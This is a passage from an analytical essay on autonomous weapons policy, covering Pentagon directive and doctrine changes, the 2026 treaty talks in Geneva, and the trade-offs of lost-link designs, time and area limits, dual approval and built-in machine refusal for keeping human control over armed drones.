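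Gallego asked six questions in his letter, about friendly fire, foreign manipulation of hastily built systems, civilians in countries that host American forces, what allies know about the weapons, the staff assigned to deal with civilian harm, and whether adversaries might use an accident to make the United States lose its bases abroad. All of these concern harm that nobody on the American side intends. None is about whether an operator could still stop a strike, although he does object generally to limits on human judgment. In an interview with NOTUS, he came closer to the political argument, saying that taking humans out of the decision makes it easier to kill people and therefore to go to war. He had not yet received a reply from Hegseth's office.

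No new directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. If none exists, the 2023 text still applies, without the clause on lost links.

The Pentagon had already revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April, without telling the public. Bloomberg obtained the document, and its report, carried by NDTV, describes a new chapter on the future. According to the chapter, a human currently initiates actions. It also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". With such systems, an attack could continue if the operator did nothing. The speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the chapter.

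The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI and keeps commanders responsible for what happens. Its chapter about the future is fair evidence of what military planners expect, but it doesn't authorise any weapon, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

Congress might put some of the rules into law. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, and would require reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS. The bill does not define that judgment in detail. Hegseth wants a four-star command for drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should reach its initial capability by 1 October 2027.

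### The treaty talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The chair of its expert group on the subject told delegates that the group had adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

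Under an earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can reach would comply if it eventually shut itself down. States should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out alone. The draft contains nothing specific on lost links. The group went on negotiating for nearly nine months, so the final wording may differ.

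The draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. That includes a drone that searches for targets after losing its link, but probably not one following a truck that its pilot marked. A treaty based on the draft would therefore not restrict most of Ukraine's target-lock drones. It would also do little to restrict police use of such weapons at a demonstration, because the draft relies on the law of armed conflict.

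Some governments wanted to require even less human control. Turkey, where the maker of the Kargu-2 is based, said the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript.

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for a review conference held every five years. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules. InfoCom (2026), a Greek news site, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russia's objections over procedure led to some formal sessions being cancelled. The talks ended past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, after hours of argument over a few words.

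The members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding treaty was still open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN vote the month before. But the convention works by consensus, and any one of its 128 parties can block a binding text again, so some observers want states to prepare for talks elsewhere.

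ICRC (2026), a working paper from the Red Cross, proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. This would do more against repression than a rule on deactivation, because it would outlaw a drone that fires on any gathering of more than five people, even if the drone had a good link to its operator. However, a protocol to this convention would still apply only in armed conflict.

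### Returning home or finishing the attack

Neither the directive nor the draft requires a particular response to a lost link, so armies still mostly choose the design. A fail-safe default completely protects the operator's veto, but it greatly reduces the number of strikes completed under jamming. In the earlier calculation, where 60 percent of links failed, it completed 34 strikes for every 100 orders, compared with 90 for fallback autonomy.

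Where nobody is jamming, a fail-safe default stops very few ordered strikes. If only 2 percent of links fail, the same figures give 83 strikes per 100 orders, compared with 85 over a link that never fails. Fear of jamming would therefore be a poor reason to object to requiring the default for any armed drone the police use, and a government could do so while its army uses something else at the front.

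Armies under heavy jamming could allow fallback autonomy only for targets that an operator has already confirmed. The earlier example can show the drawback of this rule. Suppose that 15 percent of links now fail before the operator sees the target, 45 percent fail after he has had his chance to confirm it, and 40 percent hold. As before, he refuses to confirm 8 percent of targets and would abort another 2 percent of attacks if he could.

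| Design | Strikes per 100 orders | Strikes on targets nobody confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe default | 33.9 | 0 |
| Fallback for confirmed targets only | 72.9 | 0 |
| Fallback for any target | 87.0 | 14.1 |

The restricted version gains 39 of the 53 extra strikes that unrestricted fallback would bring, and a person has confirmed every target. This is a good trade-off when jammers are small and close to what they protect. If they reach further out, so that 45 percent of links fail before confirmation and only 15 percent after, the restricted version completes just 47 strikes, and an army would be under strong pressure to drop the restriction. In either case, the operator loses the ability to abort the strike.

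### Limits of time and area

A weapon's authority to attack alone could expire, after which it would fall back to a fail-safe default. A 90-second limit would not hinder a drone that locks on from nearby, since even from two kilometres away it needs little more than a minute to reach its target. A drone flying 100 miles at 100 kilometres an hour would need authority lasting more than an hour and a half, which would also leave a long time in which it could hit the wrong target.

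Expiry limits how long a bad decision can have effects, but it doesn't let anyone stop the weapon sooner, so by itself it doesn't help an operator who objects.

Expiring permission does more to preserve the ability to refuse if it applies to a whole unit. Suppose a brigade's drones could attack without a link only while its headquarters renewed the permission every day. An officer at headquarters could then once again refuse by doing nothing, because the drones would return to a fail-safe default. But an enemy who cut the brigade off from headquarters would also disarm it within a day. Fear of the same problem led Eisenhower to predelegate the use of nuclear weapons.

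Geographic limits could prevent a weapon from attacking on its own inside the country that owns it. This would suit the United States, which mostly fights abroad, but it would have crippled Ukraine's defense of its own territory. Myanmar's army and Haiti's task force also fight at home, so the governments with the most opportunity to use such weapons on their own people would have the strongest military reason to reject the limit. A smaller forbidden zone, such as the capital, would restrict the military less, but even that could be hard to accept for a country whose capital is under attack, as Kyiv was in 2022.

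For an area limit to work, the drone must also be able to determine its position. Jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well as the link, and an enemy may be able to feed the drone a false position. If the drone is barred from attacking without a reliable position, the enemy can protect himself by disrupting its navigation, but without that rule the area limit fails whenever navigation does, even over the capital.

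### Two signatures and better links

A rule could require two separate bodies, such as a defence ministry and a parliamentary committee, to agree before anyone could switch on fallback autonomy. If they agreed before launch, jamming during the flight would not block their approval. The rule would cause delays, and some proper requests would fail.

This gives more protection if the two bodies are independent. Suppose each would turn down an improper request 30 percent of the time. If they decide separately, at least one refuses in 51 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent if the committee always follows the ministry. But if each also wrongly rejects 5 percent of proper requests, two independent bodies would block nearly 10 percent of them.

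The American senior review looks a little like this, since three officials must agree. But they approve a type of weapon, not its use in a particular place, and all three serve under the same president. The review can also be waived if one official asks and another signs.

Of the remedies here, only a link that resists jamming lets the strike go ahead while a person can still confirm the target and abort. Optical fibre provides such a link at short range, and better radios or relays can help further out, though they add cost and weight.

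A better link may be worth its extra cost. If it reduced link failures from 60 percent to 20 percent, a drone with a fail-safe default would complete 68 strikes per 100 orders instead of 34. An army that loses every drone it launches would then spend less per completed strike, as long as the better link less than doubled the price of each drone. The calculation would change if drones returned or the enemy improved its jammers. No link is perfect, so somebody still has to decide what the drone does when the link fails.

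### Machines that refuse

Engineers could also build weapons that reject some orders, as Arkin proposed. The software that checks orders would run on board, so it would still work if the link were jammed. But it might misread a scene and reject a proper order. An enemy who learned its rules could also exploit them, perhaps by parking rocket launchers next to a school.

Deciding who should write the rule is harder. If the ruler's staff write it, the machines may reject orders from everyone except him, which would make the army more obedient to him than before. Letting the supplier write it would give a company a veto over a country's wars, which raises the same worry as the dispute over Anthropic.

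A legislature would have a better claim to write the rule, at least in a democracy, because people could read it and argue about it first. Engineers would still have to turn the law into something a drone can check. A drone with working navigation could check "Do not attack inside the capital" fairly easily, but "Do not attack peaceful protesters" depends on the kind of judgment that Human Rights Watch doubts software can make. The legislature would also have to decide whether the rule outranks an order from the head of state, which the developers in Forethought's scenario left open.

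Machine refusal would also be more uniform than human refusal. If 100 drones run the same software and face the same scene, they will probably all refuse or all attack. A ruler couldn't overcome a refusal by sending another drone, as he can by finding another operator. But if whoever wrote the rule failed to foresee a case, no drone would refuse, whereas one operator in ten might have.

Most of the other designs are simple forms of machine refusal. A drone does not attack once its authority has expired or it has left its permitted area, even if its owner still wants the strike. Somebody therefore has to set the time limit and the boundaries of that area.

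### Who can change the settings

The main objection to all these remedies is that a ruler who wants obedience can have the weapon's time and area limits changed. Events in the United States give this objection some support. A deputy secretary approved the 2023 directive, so dropping the clause on lost links did not require a vote in Congress. The president then gave the department 90 days to revise the policy again. The targeting doctrine changed in April 2026, and the public heard about it only in June.

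The usual reply is that changes take time, need many people and attract attention. The plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command partly support this. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president may be able to create the command himself, but he must notify Congress within 60 days, the Senate must confirm its commander, and its special budget powers may need a new law. Vincent reports that the command itself must be authorised by statute. She also obtained the internal Pentagon memo containing the timetable, so the plans did attract attention. But the memo also says that the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

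The strongest part of the reply is the time it takes to remove a safeguard, because the crises in which rulers most need obedience are short. The Moscow coup lasted about three days, and Sheikh Hasina fled within a day of losing her army's support. If removing a safeguard takes two weeks, a ruler who starts after the crowd has gathered will not finish in time.

The number of people needed to make the change also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that it takes 50 technicians and each has a 2 percent chance of stalling it or telling a reporter. If they act independently, the chance that at least one will do so is 64 percent. If a single administrator can change the setting for every drone at once, the chance falls to 2 percent.

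Physical safeguards may last longest. If a drone lacks the sensors or computing power to recognise targets, changing a setting or sending it new software can't make it start searching for them. Police who want drones that always need an operator could buy this kind. Switching later to drones that can search on their own would mean replacing the fleet, which would take money, suppliers and probably months.

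A ruler can avoid much of this by starting in a quiet year. He can buy more capable drones for the army, citing jamming, and move them to his guard later. In the United States, a senator wrote a letter within a week of the order to revise the directive, and reporters obtained a doctrine and a memo that the Pentagon had not published. In a country without a parliamentary opposition or a free press, the technicians might be the only people who knew.
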